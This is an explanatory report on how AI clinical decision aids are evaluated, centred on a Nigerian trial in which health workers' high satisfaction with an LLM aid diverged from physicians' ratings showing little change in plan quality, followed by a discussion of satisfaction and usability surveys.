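# Clinician satisfaction as a measure of AI decision support, and when it departs from the quality of clinical decisions

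## What an AI decision aid does and where its effect can be measured

An AI decision aid is software that uses artificial intelligence to advise a clinician on a particular patient's diagnosis, tests or treatment, and leaves the decision to the clinician. A clinician here is anyone who treats patients, including the health workers and clinical officers who provide much of the primary care in countries with few physicians. Medical researchers usually classify these aids as clinical decision support systems, an older and wider class of software. *Impact of Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSS) on Clinical Outcomes* (Jain, Bodade and Pati, 2025) traces that class back to rule-based programs such as MYCIN, which helped to diagnose bacterial infections and suggested treatments. The class now includes alerts, reminders, ready-made sets of orders and diagnostic advice. *Provision of Digital Primary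 Health Care Services* (Fava and Lapão, 2024) follows the World Health Organization's classification, in which decision support for health workers means digital job aids that combine patient information with clinical protocols and the worker's own knowledge.

An AI decision aid affects the patient only through a clinician, who may follow its advice, ignore it or misread it. Its effect is therefore the difference between what the clinician does with the aid and what the same clinician would have done without it. This makes the effect harder to measure than the accuracy of a thermometer, which a laboratory can check against a better one.

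### One visit, from complaint to plan

Consider an invented visit. A woman of 34 walks into a small clinic with a fever that began three days ago. The clinical officer on duty asks her about headache, cough and vomiting, takes her temperature, looks at her throat and types a note. Notes of this kind commonly follow the SOAP format, which goes back to the American physician Lawrence Weed's work on medical records in the 1960s. The letters stand for its four parts:

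- Subjective: what the patient reports. Here, three days of fever and headache, no cough.
- Objective: what the clinician observes or measures. Here, a temperature of 38.6°C and a normal throat.
- Assessment: what the clinician thinks is wrong. Here, malaria.
- Plan: the tests, drugs, referrals and advice that follow. Here, antimalarial tablets and paracetamol.

Before the woman leaves, the officer presses a button and the aid sends the note to a large language model. A few seconds later, advice appears on the screen. It is to order a malaria test before treating her, because the note doesn't mention one; to ask about pain on passing urine, because fever without a cough can come from a urinary tract infection; and to tell her to come back if the fever lasts another two days. The officer reads the advice, may ask another question or change the plan, and then signs the note.

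*Large language model integrations in cancer decision-making* describes a large language model as generating human-like text in answer to free-text queries, often with little or no task-specific training, by drawing on associations between words in very large datasets. The practical gain for a clinic is breadth. A rule-based program needs a rule for each condition, and the clinician has to enter the findings in the form the rule requires. A language model can work from the note as the officer typed it, whatever the complaint, and it gives its reasons in sentences. But it has only the note to work from, so if the officer never asked about pain on passing urine, the model lacks that information and its advice will be just as fluent.

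Working alone, systems built on such models now do very well on hard cases. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study of one such system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), a coordinating program runs a simulated panel of clinical experts, chooses what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive. The hardest test cases were 304 puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An earlier paper on the same system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the simulation. The diagnostician, human or machine, starts with very little information and pays a realistic price for each test. Another program supplies findings on request and invents plausible results for tests the original case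 never mentioned.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases, while physicians diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. These gaps are large, although the physicians worked alone, without the specialist colleagues they might consult in a hospital. The patients were simulated, so the comparison could not measure effects on health. It also tested the system and the physicians separately, so it does not show how the system's advice would affect a clinician's decisions. A system that is right 83% of the time helps a patient only if the clinician accepts its good advice and rejects the rest.

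### Four points of measurement

Between the advice on the screen and the patient's recovery, an evaluator has four places to look.

The effect of an AI decision aid can be measured at four points. The nearest to the tool is the clinician's opinion of it. Surveys often combine two parts of this opinion, which are satisfaction, or how well users like the tool or want to keep it, and perceived usefulness, or how much they believe it improves their work. The second point is the note. An expert can read it and judge whether the history is complete, the assessment sensible and the plan in line with guidelines, as experts did in two Kenyan studies. The third point is the decisions about who gets a test, who gets a drug and who goes to hospital. Decision quality is how well these choices fit the patient's actual condition, and judging it requires evidence of that condition from outside the note,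 such as a laboratory result. The fourth point is the patient's health in the days or months that follow.

This sequence resembles a much older scheme. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966), Avedis Donabedian, a physician and health services researcher at the University of Michigan, sorted the evidence about quality into structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting, including buildings, equipment and staff qualifications. Process is what clinicians do for the patient, and outcome is what happens to the patient's health. An AI decision aid is equipment, so it belongs to structure, while the note and the decisions belong to process. The clinician's opinion of the aid does not fit easily into any of the three categories. It is a user's judgement of equipment, and it counts as evidence about process only so far as clinicians can tell whether their own decisions have improved.

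Process is split here into the decisions and the note because the decisions are the care, while the note only describes it. Donabedian discussed how far an assessor can trust the medical record to be complete and truthful. Software that produces fluent medical text makes this problem worse, since it can improve the note without changing the care.

Suppose the woman with the fever has a urinary infection and no malaria. Without the aid, the officer writes two lines and prescribes antimalarial tablets. With it, the officer writes half a page, noting that her neck is not stiff, listing three possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and specifying when she should return. Any expert would grade the longer note higher, and the officer is also pleased and rates the tool five out of five. But malaria is common in the district and the officer felt sure of it from the start, so the plan still contains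 antimalarial tablets and no blood or urine test. The tool has raised the opinion score and the note's grade without changing the officer's wrong decision or the woman's health.

A better decision can also leave the patient's health unchanged. Suppose instead that the officer orders a malaria test, gets a negative result and withholds the tablets, and that the fever comes from a passing virus. This decision is better because it spares the patient a useless drug, but she recovers by the end of the week either way. Most primary care patients get better whatever anyone does, so finding no change in health is weak evidence that decisions stayed the same.

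A proxy outcome is a measure that evaluators use in place of the result that matters because it is cheaper or quicker to obtain. The first three points can all serve as proxies for the patient's health, and the first two can also serve as proxies for decision quality. Checking whether any of them is a good proxy requires measuring both the proxy and the result it replaces. Fava and Lapão reached a similar conclusion. They compared 18 reviews of digital primary care, found mixed results on service quality and patients' health, and asked researchers to examine the whole path from implementation to service quality to clinical condition.

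### What trials have found along the way

Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, searched for studies published from 2011 to 2025 in which clinicians used such tools with real patients, and found ten. Understanding the results requires four statistical terms, which appear in nearly every evaluation.

In a randomised study, chance decides who gets the tool, so on average the groups differ in nothing else. Six of the ten studies were randomised, five of them by clusters such as whole practices. In a non-randomised study of a tool for urinary infections, treatment success rose from 75% to 80% after the tool was introduced, but other things may have changed over the same period, and the reviewers judged the risk of bias serious.

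An odds ratio compares how common an event is in two groups. The odds are the number of patients with the event divided by the number without it, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. In a trial of AI-read electrocardiograms, clinicians newly diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1% of patients with the tool and 1.6% without it, an odds ratio of 1.32. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. In the electrocardiogram trial, it ran from 1.01 to 1.61, just excluding 1. For an algorithm that flags possible dementia in health records, the odds ratio for new diagnoses was 0.84, with an interval of 0.63 to 1.11, which is compatible with a modest increase in detection, no effect or some decrease.

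Blinding means that the people who give or judge the care do not know who had the tool. It is rarely possible for clinicians, who can see what is on their screens, and this is one reason to be careful with what they report. The ten studies include a trial of an aid for childhood asthma that measured both clinicians' reports and children's results. Clinicians estimated that they needed 3.5 minutes to review a child's record with the aid and 11.3 minutes without it. Only 28 of 42 answered the survey, nobody timed them, and they knew which tool they were rating. Asthma attacks occurred in 12% of the children whose clinicians had the aid and in 15% of the others. The odds ratio was 0.82, with an interval from 0.37 to 1.96, which ranges from well under half the odds to almost double. The trial, with 184 children, therefore leaves open whether the aid helped them, and the time clinicians believed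 they saved is not evidence that it did.

A trial of a tool for preventing falls caused by medication found a similar gap. General practitioners and patients both scored their shared decision-making higher with the tool, and satisfaction with communication improved. The main question was whether prescriptions changed, and the result was inconclusive, with an odds ratio of 2.09 and an interval from 0.42 to 10.40. In a trial with physiotherapists, fewer patients reached an important improvement in function with the aid (59.7%) than with usual care (70.3%), though the difference was smaller than the 15% the researchers had set in advance as clinically important. The physiotherapists had used the aid mainly to reinforce what they already did.

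Jain, Wu and Wang conclude that neither of the two trials that measured outcomes important to patients, the asthma trial and the physiotherapy trial, showed a benefit. Their ten systems were image classifiers, risk scores and similar tools. None was a large language model, so the finding applies to newer aids only as a warning about method. However, an October 2026 review of AI across healthcare, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, includes a US study of 6,848 patients with pneumonia in which decision support was associated with lower odds of death within 30 days (odds ratio 0.62, adjusted for differences between patients). The same review found a clear difference between tools that hospitals had built into their workflow and tools that only issued alerts.

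### Why so many evaluations ask for opinions

Clinicians' opinions of a decision aid are easy to collect. A question on the screen after each visit gets an answer the same day for every patient, including those who had no test and never came back. Grading notes takes hours of an expert's time. Judging decisions requires a reliable finding about each patient's condition, including patients the clinician saw no reason to test.

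Measuring patients' health costs even more, because someone has to trace them afterwards and because bad outcomes are uncommon. By the standard formula, a simple randomised trial needs about 2,000 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 15% to 12% in attacks, the outcome in the asthma trial. Clinicians' opinions are also useful in their own right, because clinicians will soon stop opening a tool that they find slow or irritating.

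How often researchers rely on clinicians' opinions of a tool depends on which studies are counted. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review of 45 studies, found that 33 (73%) measured performance, mostly as the share of decisions that were correct. Twenty (44%) measured clinicians' attitudes, and 18 (40%) measured their actions, such as whether they switched a diagnosis after advice. Only five measured all three. The 20 studies of attitudes usually asked about trust, and just seven asked whether the tool was useful or good. Measuring accuracy on a set of test cases is very different from measuring it in a clinic, and none of the three categories covers patients' health.

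Studies measure patients' health less often. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, found that four of 26 studies of treatment decisions measured patients' clinical outcomes and six measured changes in the decisions or their safety. *Artificial Intelligence in Outpatient Primary Care* likewise describes most studies of decision support as pilots or simulations that rarely tracked effects on patients. Patient outcomes were more common in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, an October 2026 review in which five of 11 studies reported them. All five also reported outcomes for clinicians and the health system. Jain, Wu and Wang excluded reports that measured only opinion, so their figures can't be used to estimate the share of studies that measured it.

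Counts like these show what researchers measured, but not whether clinicians' opinions would have given the same answer as more demanding measures. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, a small study, addresses that question directly. Physicians put 25 real clinical dilemmas to three language models and rated the answers, then rated further answers without knowing whether a model or a human had written them. The typical score was about the same in both rounds, so knowing the source does not seem to have swayed them much. But their satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature that the answers cited. The researchers did not assess whether the advice was clinically correct or what happened to the patients, so the study offers only indirect evidence about care. Finding out whether satisfied clinicians also make better decisions requires collecting opinions and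 decisions for the same patients, as researchers did in a study in Nigeria.

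## A Nigerian study that compared opinion with decisions for the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study of 660 patients and 21 health workers in Kano, the largest city in northern Nigeria. Two economists, two physicians and a computer scientist ran the study from January 30 to May 26, 2025. After each visit, the researchers asked the health worker's opinion of an AI decision aid. They also had a physician judge the two plans the worker had written for that patient, one without the aid and one with it.

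The study took place at two private clinics run by EHA Clinics Nigeria. At one, most patients normally see a community health extension worker. These workers have a three-year diploma focused on outreach and basic care, and in understaffed public clinics they may be a patient's main clinician. At the other, most patients normally see a medical officer, the Nigerian title for a physician with a medical degree and an internship. During the study, every patient at both clinics saw a health worker first and then a physician.

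Most of the patients were young adults, and 64% were female. The entry criteria in the trial's public record, Yale University's *Can Feedback From a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, excluded emergencies, injuries, births and people who came only for a check-up, such as a blood pressure reading. The patients enrolled were still harder cases than a health worker usually sees. The workers said that outside the study they would have referred 77% of these patients to a physician.

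### Two plans for every patient

The health worker took the history, examined the patient and wrote a SOAP note. The plan was conditional. For example, a worker could order a malaria test and prescribe a malaria drug that the patient would get only if the test was positive. The clinic's record system then sent the note to a large language model with a fixed set of instructions, called a prompt.

The researchers prompted the model to act as an attending physician and give brief advice that the worker could use at once, ideally opening with two or three short sentences. They listed the tests the clinic could run and told the model to suggest one only when it was critical to the diagnosis or treatment. They also gave rules for five conditions. For example, the model was to treat high blood pressure as a low priority and address it only if the patient had signs of a severe heart condition.

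Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) call the model GPT-4 in *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?*. In a second registry entry for the trial, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, Abaluck (2025) specifies the September 2024 version of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model.

The worker read the advice and could revise the note, so each patient had an unassisted plan and an assisted plan, which were identical if the worker changed nothing. In training, the researchers had told the workers to treat the advice as possibly flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with.

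For ethical reasons, the health workers did not act on either plan. They ordered no tests, gave no treatment and did not tell patients their diagnoses. Each patient then saw an on-site physician, who took a new history, examined the patient, made an independent plan and provided treatment. After examining the patient, this physician also judged the health worker's plans. Research staff had asked patients to treat the two consultations as separate and to repeat everything they had already said.

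Research staff then offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms, unless the physician had already ordered them. They ran these tests over the next day or two, so the results could not influence the physician's decisions about testing. Usually that evening or the next day, the physician read the full record with the new results, completed a final note and judged the health worker's two plans, labelled A and B, without knowing which was which.

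Most trials can only estimate an aid's effect by comparing different patients. Here both plans existed for the same patient, by the same worker, on the same day. The researchers estimated the effect with an equation that can be written as

Y = a + b·T + c·F + e

Y is the physician's rating of one plan, for example 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it does not. T is 1 for the assisted plan and 0 for the unassisted one, so b is the effect of the aid. F is 1 for the plan that the physician read first and 0 for the other, so c is the effect of being read first. The term a has a separate value for each patient and accounts for whatever is the same for both plans, such as how ill the patient is. The term e is the random error. Only patients whose two plans got different ratings affect the estimate of b.

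The physicians examined each patient and saw the test results before they judged the plans, so they had information that the health workers lacked. Some of the errors they found therefore come from missing information rather than poor reasoning by the worker. This raises the error rate of both plans but favours neither, because the worker wrote both from the same consultation.

### What the health workers thought

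The health workers answered three questions about the aid after each patient, and their answers are available for 642 visits. They said the feedback had helped them provide better care at 95% of visits and had improved their documentation at 95%. They reported a medical error in the advice at three visits (0.5%).

Nineteen clinicians answered a longer questionnaire when they left the study. All 19 wanted to use the tool in future, 18 felt more confident in their decisions with it, and 17 trusted its advice. However, eight of 18 found the advice too vague, eight found it too wordy, and ten (56%) agreed that it had contained errors.

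The three reports came from at most three workers, so at least seven workers remembered errors at the end that they had never reported on the day, unless the missing reports were among the 18 visits whose answers were lost. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the form discouraged reports, and their pre-analysis plan makes this plausible. The plan (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2025) specified that workers who reported an error should also describe it in writing, while those who said the advice had helped had nothing more to type.

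The two questions also cover different amounts of experience, since the exit question covers every patient the worker had seen. If errors are spread evenly and each worker sees 30 patients, about the average in the study, an error rate of 0.5% per visit means that only 14% of workers would ever meet an error. For 56% of them to meet one, the rate would have to be about 2.7%, more than five times what they reported. That figure still covers only the errors that workers recognised.

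Abaluck and colleagues had planned to record workers' answers on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but reported them as yes or no. A worker who found the advice mildly useful therefore counts the same as one who thought it had saved the patient. Because workers answered yes at 95% of visits, their answers can hardly distinguish the visits where the aid helped from those where it did not.

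The workers acted on what they read, changing the tests in 33% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the prescriptions in 54%. So their praise was more than politeness towards the researchers. From the survey and these counts alone, a reader would reasonably conclude that the aid often improved care.

### What the on-site physicians found

The physicians' ratings come from a smaller group of patients. Until February 25, a fault in the record system meant that the unassisted plan always carried the label A, and the physicians always read it first. The researchers discarded the physicians' ratings from those weeks, which left 491 patients. They kept the full 660 for comparisons that don't depend on physicians' opinions. The results cover 450 of the 491. According to Abaluck's *Replication Package* (2025), a server disruption between April 10 and May 10 destroyed some of the survey data, which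 may explain most of the shortfall.

The physicians judged that 43% of the unassisted plans lacked a diagnosis that needed treatment, 38% lacked a medication and 41% lacked care instructions, such as advice on home care. About a fifth contained a wrong or unnecessary drug, and nearly as many contained a wrong diagnosis.

With the aid, the share of plans that lacked a medication fell by 2.5 percentage points, a net change of about one plan in 40, and the share that lacked care instructions fell by 2.2 points. Both changes are statistically significant but small. The workers altered the diagnosis in 41% of their plans, but the share with a missing diagnosis did not change, and the share with a wrong one changed by 0.2 points.

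Testing got slightly worse by the physicians' standard. The number of tests they considered unlikely to be useful rose from 0.080 to 0.102 per patient, or about one more for every 45 patients. However, the researchers asked the physicians only whether each test in the plan was useful, not whether a test was missing, so this measure would not capture the benefit if the aid prompted a worker to order a necessary test. The laboratory results can partly make up for this omission, and they showed no significant rise in the detection of the three conditions.

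None of the physicians' main ratings of error and harm changed significantly. They found some error in the treatment in 64% of unassisted plans, and this share was 0.9 percentage points lower with the aid. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2, which rules out a large improvement on this measure. The share of plans that could cause short-term harm fell by 1.8 points from 52%, and the share that carried a risk of permanent harm fell by 0.9 points from 9%.

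It is unclear whether the aid reduced the most harmful plans, which the researchers identified with a scale of healthy time lost. The paper's text reports a fall of 1.1 points, significant at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. Its table gives a fall of 0.9 points and marks it as not significant. If the aid does prevent a few serious mistakes, a study of this size could easily fail to detect this.

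The most direct comparison with the workers' opinion is the physician's judgment of which plan would do less harm. The physician judged the two plans equally harmful in 51% of cases, so the assisted plan could have been safer for at most 49% of patients. Yet the workers reported better care at 95% of visits. The assisted plan was only 2.8 percentage points more likely than the unassisted one to get the better rating, a difference well within the range of chance. Some of the workers' approval may reflect benefits that a harm rating does not measure, such as a clearer explanation to the patient, but these seem unlikely to account for all of the gap.

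The researchers also measured the concordance of the same plans, which is how closely a health worker's plan matched the one a physician made for the same patient. This measure requires no rating from the physician. Two of the researchers first grouped similar diagnoses and drugs, so that a syrup and a tablet of the same medicine would count as a match. They did this without knowing which note an entry came from.

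The unassisted plan contained a drug that the physician had not prescribed in 81% of cases, and lacked one that the physician had prescribed in 66%. With the aid, these shares fell by 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points. For diagnoses, the corresponding shares were 65% and 73%, and they fell by 1.1 and 0.2 points. Only the 1.4-point change was statistically significant at the 10% level. The average number of drugs in the plan that the physician had not prescribed rose slightly, from 1.68 to 1.73 per patient.

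A physician's plan is an imperfect standard, since physicians also make mistakes and two good plans can differ. Concordance also gives a missing vitamin the same weight as a missing antibiotic. But the physicians' ratings have different weaknesses, and both methods show that the aid changed many plans while bringing them hardly any closer to what a physician would do.

### How the order and the guesses affected the ratings

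The physicians judged whichever plan they read first more harshly. Reading a plan first made them 2.7 percentage points more likely to find an error in it, which is three times the estimated effect of the aid. It also made them 7.2 points less likely to rate that plan the less harmful of the two.

These figures show why the researchers were right to discard the early ratings. Reviewers judged the first plan they saw more harshly, and the unassisted plan always came first, so the aid would have appeared to help even if it did nothing. Random order largely removes the problem, because each kind of plan came first about half the time.

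For the question about less harm, the paper gives 26.3% as the average for unassisted plans. That figure applies only to unassisted plans the physician read second, because the equation accounts for the order effect with a separate term for plans read first. It is therefore not the share of all patients for whom the unassisted plan was better, and adding the 2.8 points to it does not give the share for whom the assisted plan was better.

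As a check, the researchers compared only the plans that physicians read before seeing the alternative. This comparison is much less precise because it is between different patients. The estimated rate of any error fell by 1.6 points, with a standard error of 4.5, which is consistent with the main result but also with no effect or an increase.

Blinding was imperfect too. After reading both plans, the physicians tried to guess which one the worker had written with the aid. They were right for 50% of patients, wrong for 36% and unsure for the rest. When they did guess, they were right 58% of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

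Physicians were 16 points more likely to rate a plan the less harmful one when they guessed that it was the assisted plan. Physicians who resented the technology would be expected to do the opposite. The physicians in the study may have favoured AI, in which case the imperfect blinding made the aid look better than it was. Or they may have decided which plan was better and then guessed that it was the assisted one. When the researchers adjusted for the guesses, the effect on any error shrank from 0.9 to 0.4 points. Under either explanation, there is no sign that prejudice against AI hid a real benefit.

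The researchers also had GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, rate the harm in place of the physicians. Its ratings were much stricter, with possible short-term harm in 96% of the unassisted plans. The ratings showed no order effect, and the improvement with the aid was again small and not significant.

### Two groups of doctors, the same 59 patients

The physicians who had worked with the plans so far knew the patients. The researchers also recruited three academic physicians from Bayero University and Aminu Kano Teaching Hospital, both in Kano, as retrospective reviewers, who grade care from the written record without having seen the patient. Each had four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine. They did their reviews in September and October 2025, months after the visits.

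Two of the three reviewed each case. They first read the on-site physician's notes and all the test results, and reported a serious error by the physician in only two cases. Then they rated the health worker's two plans in random order on the same questions the on-site physicians had answered, again without knowing which was which.

They reviewed 59 patients. The researchers had picked these patients because the on-site physician had either rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or seen a large difference between the two plans. The table compares the two groups' ratings. The first three rows give the change with the aid in percentage points, with the figure for unassisted plans in brackets. The last row gives the difference between the assisted and unassisted plans in the chance of being rated less harmful.

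| Rating | On-site physicians, 450 patients | On-site physicians, the 59 | Academic reviewers, the 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | −0.9 (64%) | −3.6 (93%) | −15.8 (63%) |
| Short-term harm | −1.8 (52%) | −5.0 (90%) | −12.5 (50%) |
| Risk of permanent harm | −0.9 (9%) | −6.5 (47%) | −8.4 (20%) |
| Less harmful than the other plan | +2.8 | −7.1 | +25.4 |

All four results from the academic reviewers are statistically significant, and none from the on-site physicians are. An evaluator who had hired only the academics would have reported that the aid prevents errors and makes care safer, which is also what the health workers themselves thought.

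Two results do not necessarily differ from each other just because one is significant and the other is not. The on-site physicians' estimates are very uncertain because they cover only 59 patients. A rough calculation that treats the two groups as independent gives a gap in "any error" of 12 points with a standard error of about 6.5, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The gap on which plan was less harmful is 32 points with a standard error of about 14, which is harder to attribute to chance. The two groups' estimates of the risk of permanent harm are close together.

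The researchers also used Cohen's kappa to measure how often individual ratings agreed. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Between the on-site physicians and the academics, it was 0.03 to 0.06 for short-term harm, which is barely better than chance, and about 0.3 for permanent harm.

Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of patients. The on-site physicians saw short-term harm in 90% of the unassisted plans, partly because the researchers had picked cases that those same physicians had rated badly. The academics, who had not rated the cases before, saw it in 50%. Two groups with such different thresholds can't agree often. But a stricter threshold would not by itself change which of two plans a doctor prefers, and the kappa for those preferences was also low, at 0.20 to 0.29.

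### Better training or better knowledge of the patient

When the researchers read the cases by hand, the disagreement seemed to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The aid had led health workers to add care for the condition, and the academics gave these additions much more credit than the on-site physicians did.

The model gave such advice despite the instruction in the prompt. In the sample response the researchers published, the patient has a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. The first recommendation is to measure it again and, if it stays high, to start or adjust treatment before giving an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The response mentions no sign of a severe heart condition. A reader of the record would probably approve, because untreated high blood pressure causes strokes and heart disease years later and some painkillers raise it further.

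Abaluck and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement. The academics, who had more training, may have been better at recognising future risks, in which case the aid improved care and the on-site physicians missed the improvement. Alternatively, the on-site physicians may have learned something from talking to the patient that was not in the notes. They might have thought that treating the blood pressure would not help with the immediate complaint, that the patient did not care about it, or that the treatment would not succeed. Treatment could fail, for example, if the patient stopped taking the daily tablets after a week.

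Several details of the study bear on the choice, and they support different answers. The entry criteria excluded people who had come for a blood pressure check, so these patients had all come about something else. Blood pressure was plausibly not their priority, but that does not lower their risk of a stroke. The on-site physicians also had to rate each plan against their own diagnosis and imagine the patient receiving it instead of their own plan, so a physician who had decided not to treat the blood pressure would see little gain in a plan that did.

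However, the academics found serious errors in only two of the on-site physicians' own cases, which would be surprising if those physicians had routinely neglected dangerous blood pressure. The figures for permanent harm also fit the first explanation badly. If the academics were better at seeing long-term risk, the two groups' estimates of the aid's effect should differ most for permanent harm, but that is where they differ least.

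The researchers have leaned towards different explanations of the academics' ratings. On the reproducibility page, Sautmann and colleagues describe a gap between reviews of charts and "real-world clinical relevance", which suggests that the record misled the academics. In the abstract of the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues connect the ratings with improved management of long-term risk. The study does not show which explanation is right, because nobody followed the patients to find out who took blood pressure tablets and what happened to them.

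### Limits of the study

The health workers knew that nobody would carry out their plans, so they faced no pressure from patients who insist on antibiotics or employers who profit from selling them, as they might in an ordinary clinic. They also knew that the researchers would examine what they wrote. Both conditions probably made the unassisted plans more careful than usual, which left the aid fewer mistakes to correct. Even so, the on-site physicians found errors in most of those plans.

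The study had no group of workers who reviewed their plans without advice, so some of the improvement between the two plans might come from the chance to think again. A worker who expects feedback may also put less effort into the first draft. Either effect would make the aid look better than it is, so neither can explain why the physicians saw so little benefit. But if workers learned from the advice in earlier visits and wrote better first drafts, the difference between the two plans would shrink even though the aid was working. Abaluck and colleagues planned to look for such a trend, but the published paper does not report one.

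The academic reviewers' figures apply only to the 59 selected patients. The researchers chose those cases to learn how the two groups of doctors differ, so the 15.8-point fall in errors is not an estimate of what the academics would have found among all 660 patients. They might have seen little change in ordinary cases, where the on-site physicians also mostly saw little.

Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (slides, September 2025) add that the study took place outside the malaria season and that health workers at EHA Clinics are better trained than average. Less experienced workers might gain more from the same advice, but they might also be worse at spotting when it is wrong.

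In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such aids for frontline health workers are "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. That conclusion is fair for the aid they tested but weaker for aids in general, because the study used one prompt and one small model from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. A better model might give better advice, but it would still have to work from the health worker's note. When the researchers replaced the worker's account of the symptoms and examination with the physician's, the advice on tests came closer to the physician's decisions, but most of the gap remained.

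## Asking clinicians: how to survey satisfaction and usefulness

In Kano, health workers saw far more benefit from the aid than did the physicians who judged the same plans. A more careful survey might have narrowed that gap, because the answers depend on who asks, who answers and which opinion they are asked to give.

### Which opinion the question is about

Many questionnaires about new software are based on the technology acceptance model (TAM), which Fred Davis published in 1989 to predict whether people would take up a computer system. The model combines perceived usefulness, which is how much a person expects the system to improve their performance at work, with perceived ease of use, which is how effortless they expect it to be to use. According to *Comparison of Four TAM Item Formats*, Davis drafted 14 statements for each measure and kept six of each. MeasuringU's *Measuring Usefulness*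 reprints the usefulness statements, which include "Using [this product] would improve my job performance".

Usefulness and ease of use are easy to confuse with trust, intention to use, and satisfaction. Jansen-Kosterink, van Velsen and Cabrita (2021), in *Clinician acceptance of complex clinical decision support systems for treatment allocation*, measured several of these separately in a survey of 98 Dutch clinicians about a decision aid for back pain. The statements on trust and intention below come from their questionnaire, and the one on satisfaction is invented.

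| Opinion | What the clinician judges | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | Whether the tool improves their work | "Using [this product] would improve my job performance" |
| Ease of use | How much effort it takes | "I thought the system was easy to use" |
| Satisfaction | Whether they like it or want to keep it | "Overall, I am happy with this tool" |
| Trust | Whether its advice is competent and honest | "The Back-UP system will be honest in its advice" |
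| Intention to use | What they expect to do | "I hope that Back-UP becomes available to me" |

A clinical officer can find a tool easy to use and learn nothing from it, or keep using one they dislike because their manager expects it. The Dutch clinicians had watched a silent animation about a 62-year-old man but had not used the aid, so their answers about usefulness were expectations. Davis also used "would" in his statements because he wanted to predict future use. If clinicians have already worked with a tool, the evaluator should put the statements in the past tense.

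The model predicts use fairly well. In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), people's intention to use a system and their actual use correlated at 0.63 at the end of 14 weeks, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variation in intention. Clinicians who call a decision aid useful will therefore probably keep using it, but neither figure measures whether users did better work.

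### How the scores work

The System Usability Scale, which John Brooke published in 1996, consists of ten statements that users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as the one on ease of use in the table. The even-numbered ones are unfavourable, such as "I found the system very cumbersome to use". *AI-Based Rehabilitation System for Congenital Muscular Torticollis*, a usability study, gives all ten and the scoring rule, which can be written as

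Score = 2.5 × [sum of (answer − 1) for odd statements + sum of (5 − answer) for even statements]

Each statement contributes between 0 and 4 points, and multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. A clinical officer who gives every favourable statement a 4 and every unfavourable one a 2 gets 3 points for each, for a score of 75. A colleague who circles 4 for every statement gets 3 points for each of the five favourable statements and 1 point for each of the five unfavourable ones, for a score of 50. Alternating the statements thus keeps a habit of agreeing from inflating the score. But when Davis mixed favourable and unfavourable statements in his early drafts, the answers grouped by tone instead of by topic, and he changed the questionnaire.

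The score is not a percentage, and researchers usually treat anything above 68 as better than average usability. In *AI System Usability and Learning Engagement in Nursing Simulation*, students' average answer was 3.26 out of 5 after answers to the unfavourable statements were reverse-scored. That is slightly above the midpoint of the answer scale, but it converts to a score of 56.4, well below 68.

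In *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model*, twenty physicians tried an AI decision aid for infections and gave it a median usability score of 82, which is very good. But none of the questionnaire's ten statements is about whether the advice is correct, so an aid that recommended the wrong antibiotic quickly and clearly could score just as well.

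The net promoter score comes from marketing and needs only one question: "How likely are you, from 0 to 10, to recommend this to a colleague?" People who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, 7 or 8 passives, and 0 to 6 detractors.

Net promoter score = percentage of promoters − percentage of detractors

The result runs from −100 to 100 and discards most of the detail in clinicians' answers. Ten clinicians who all choose 8 produce a score of 0, as does a group in which five choose 10 and five choose 0. Jansen-Kosterink and colleagues counted willingness to recommend as part of intention to use, which seems right.

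### A score of 81, or 45, or 0

DR. INFO is an AI tool that answers physicians' typed questions with cited medical literature. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25 physicians and four medical students in Portugal who each used the tool for five working days in October 2025. After each day's use, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether it had saved them time (average 4.27) and whether it had helped them improve their clinical decisions (average 4.16). At the end they answered the net promoter question, and the published score was 81.2.

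Only 16 of the 29 answered that last question. Of these, 13 (81%) were promoters and three (19%) were passives. The published score is 13 divided by 16. The score for all 29 would depend on how the other 13 would have answered.

| Assumption about the 13 | Promoters | Passives | Detractors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 13 | 3 | 0 | 81.2 |
| All promoters | 26 | 3 | 0 | 89.7 |
| All passives | 13 | 16 | 0 | 44.8 |
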